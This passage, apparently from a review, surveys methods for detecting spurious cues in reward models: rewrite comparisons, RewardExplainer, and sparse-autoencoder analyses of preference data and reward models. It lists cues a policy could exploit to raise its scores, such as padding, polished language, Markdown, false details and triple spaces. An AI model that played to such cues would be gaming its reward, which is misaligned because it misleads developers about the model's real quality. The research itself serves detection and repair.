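To save money, Wang and colleagues compared each original answer with a single rewrite, whereas RATE compares two rewrites. Any incidental improvements in the rewrite therefore count as effects of the cue. To limit this, they told the rewriting models not to correct mistakes, and a cue passed the last test only if at least two of the three models produced the effect. These precautions work less well if the models tend to make the same incidental changes. Such changes are a more serious problem for a small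 effect, such as 0.41 points for triple spaces, than for 2.52 points for false details.

They also tested whether the search misses cues. They added a bias to an ordinary reward model's scores for one of three cues: an opening such as "Sure", section headers, or lists. They then added random noise to represent everything else that affects a score. The language model could still propose that cue when the noise was large compared with the bias. It succeeded most often when some sampled answers had the cue and others didn't, and least often when almost none or almost all had it. Each setting had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.

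This test covers only the first step, which depends on association, so it doesn't measure how often later rounds find a cue that the sample lacks, as they did with triple spaces. A separate comparison gives some evidence that those rounds help. With 320 candidates in total, five rounds of variation produced stronger and more diverse biases than three rounds, and three did better than testing all the candidates at once. Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, so the ranking could change if the comparison were repeated.

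A cue that is absent from the sample may also matter less in practice, because training at first hardly changes how often a language model shows a cue that it almost never shows. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such cues are worth knowing about because it is hard to predict which ones will appear during training. An observational search would be enough to predict the first effects of training, but finding cues that a language model might start showing later requires a search that can go beyond the sample.

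### Reasons that fit the answers

*RewardExplainer* looks for cues by training a language model, the explainer, to read two answers and write reasons why a reward model scored one higher. A reason passes only if adding the behaviour it describes to the lower-scoring answer raises that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer lowers that answer's score. The explainer first learns to imitate reasons written by GPT-4o, then trains on comparisons between its own passing and failing reasons.

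For the reward model FsfairX and an explainer built on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the results on 300 new pairs with three reasons each were:

| Result | Before training on test results | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the behaviour raises the lower score | 45.0% | 65.3% |
| Removing it lowers the higher score | 42.5% | 58.6% |
| Both | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| A judge can tell from the reason which answer scored higher | 73.6% | 91.6% |

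GPT-4o's own reasons passed both tests 35.6% of the time. After training, nearly all of the explainer's reasons described a difference between the answers and got its direction right, yet more than half failed at least one test. So a reason can accurately describe how two answers differ without explaining why their scores differ. People who guess at the cause by reading high-scoring and low-scoring answers can make the same mistake, so their guesses need testing too.

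The test is also lenient, because any change in the expected direction counts, however small. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower a score, and the two edits were unrelated, a quarter of all reasons would pass by chance. But some reasons may fail because of the editor, so a failure doesn't prove that the reward model ignores the behaviour. The percentages in the table match a total of 900 reasons, so they probably include some that the editor could not apply to the text.

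Passing the test doesn't prove the proposed reason either. For a prompt asking why cattle can fly, the proposed reason was that the higher-scoring answer responded directly before giving context. The editor added "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the other answer, and its score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. But that answer had referred to cattle's wings, so the reward model may have responded to the correction itself instead of its position.

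Another example shows a more likely fault. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B scored two wrong answers to the equation 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose solution is v = −1. It preferred the answer that gave 24 after a series of steps to the one that gave 4 with no working. Adding steps to the answer of 4 raised its score by 1.3 points, and removing the steps from the answer of 24 lowered its score by 3.6.

To find spurious cues with this method, the researchers kept reasons that passed both tests and came from pairs where the reward model disagreed with a human preference. For RM-Mistral-7B, they found six cues from 50 pairs, including padding, polished language, repeating the user's details and precise statements of uncertainty. An intervention alone doesn't show whether a cue is spurious. The human preference provides a standard for judging that, although a single preference can be mistaken. The human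 may also have rejected a polished answer for another reason, such as a factual error.

They then retrained the reward models on pairs in which the losing answer had one of the cues. On a benchmark of answers designed to exploit reward models, RM-Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on having found the cues. The same was true of FsfairX, which rose from 70.2% to 77.8% with the cue pairs and to 74.8% with ordinary data.

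### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders can find candidate features in a model's internal numbers, so a language model doesn't have to guess them from the text. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) use one to describe preference data in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. For each pair of responses, they subtract one response's embedding, a list of numbers that encodes its content, from the other's. The autoencoder learns 32 features of these differences, about four of which are active for any pair.

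A language model names each feature after reading five pairs in which the feature is strongly active. The researchers drop names that don't predict the feature's activity in other pairs. They then fit a logistic regression of the annotators' choices on each feature, controlling for the difference in length.

Some of the results would be hard to anticipate. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainable and eco-friendly options had a win rate 34 percentage points lower. In Chatbot Arena data, responses with Markdown formatting had a win rate 19 points higher, and refusals had a win rate 31 points lower. In hh-rlhf, by contrast, responses that complied with violent or illegal requests did worse than refusals. A developer who combined Chatbot Arena and hh-rlhf data would train on conflicting preferences about refusals.

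These are associations, and the regression controls only for length. Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure the features affect people's choices, but "features need not be causal in order for models to learn them." This is a good reason to search preference data, though it doesn't show which features a particular reward model has learned. For example, neither BERT nor RoBERTa used the cue with an odds ratio of 10. The features also leave out part of what a reward model can learn, since they predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same kind of data.

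Movva and colleagues did test one feature by changing the training data. They relabelled harmful examples in the Chatbot Arena data, where voters had often preferred unsafe answers to refusals. This raised the safety score on RewardBench2 by 37% without reducing overall performance. This kind of experiment shows what a model learns from a feature of the data without anyone having to rewrite responses.

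Other researchers apply sparse autoencoders to the reward model itself. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses GPT-4o to describe the features, and classifies them as positive or negative according to whether their activity correlates with human preferences. One positive feature responds to structured calculations and another to ethical considerations such as privacy. The correlation shows that people tend to prefer responses with those features, but testing whether a feature raises the reward model's score requires changing the feature's activity.

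*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) instead starts by making edits that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or adding a sentence that calls the answer safe, until the reward model reverses its preference. It then looks for features that became unusually active and suppresses them, which reduces the number of wrong preferences. This kind of search doesn't need an association between a cue and people's choices, but someone still has to decide what kinds of edits to try.

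### Good reasoning or a finished answer?

Internal features can also be misnamed. For *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 solutions with high rewards and 1,000 with low rewards, and trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations for them. The full set of 16,384 features did not separate the two groups, but a selected subset separated them clearly, with a silhouette score of 0.79, where 0 means no separation and 1 is perfect. The features in this subset could easily be mistaken for features of good reasoning.

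But the high-reward solutions were also longer (a median of 1,211 words, against 453 for the others), and more of them had a boxed final answer (99% against 69%). Length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section alone separated the groups with an AUC of 0.70. The 0.79 is also inflated, because the researchers chose features that separated these solutions and then measured the separation on the same solutions. An existing autoencoder trained on ordinary text found no such separation.

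Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. Their evidence is only moderate, because a simple text classifier still reached an AUC of 0.83 after they removed the words and symbols that mark a final answer, so differences in vocabulary must have mattered too. Either way, the separation is not evidence that the features represent reasoning quality.

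The activations came from a language model, not a reward model, but anyone who searches a reward model for features of high-scoring answers could make the same mistake. Nagilla and colleagues did no interventions. A simple one would be to delete the boxed answer from a well-reasoned solution, add one to a poor solution, and see which of the two activates the supposed reasoning features.
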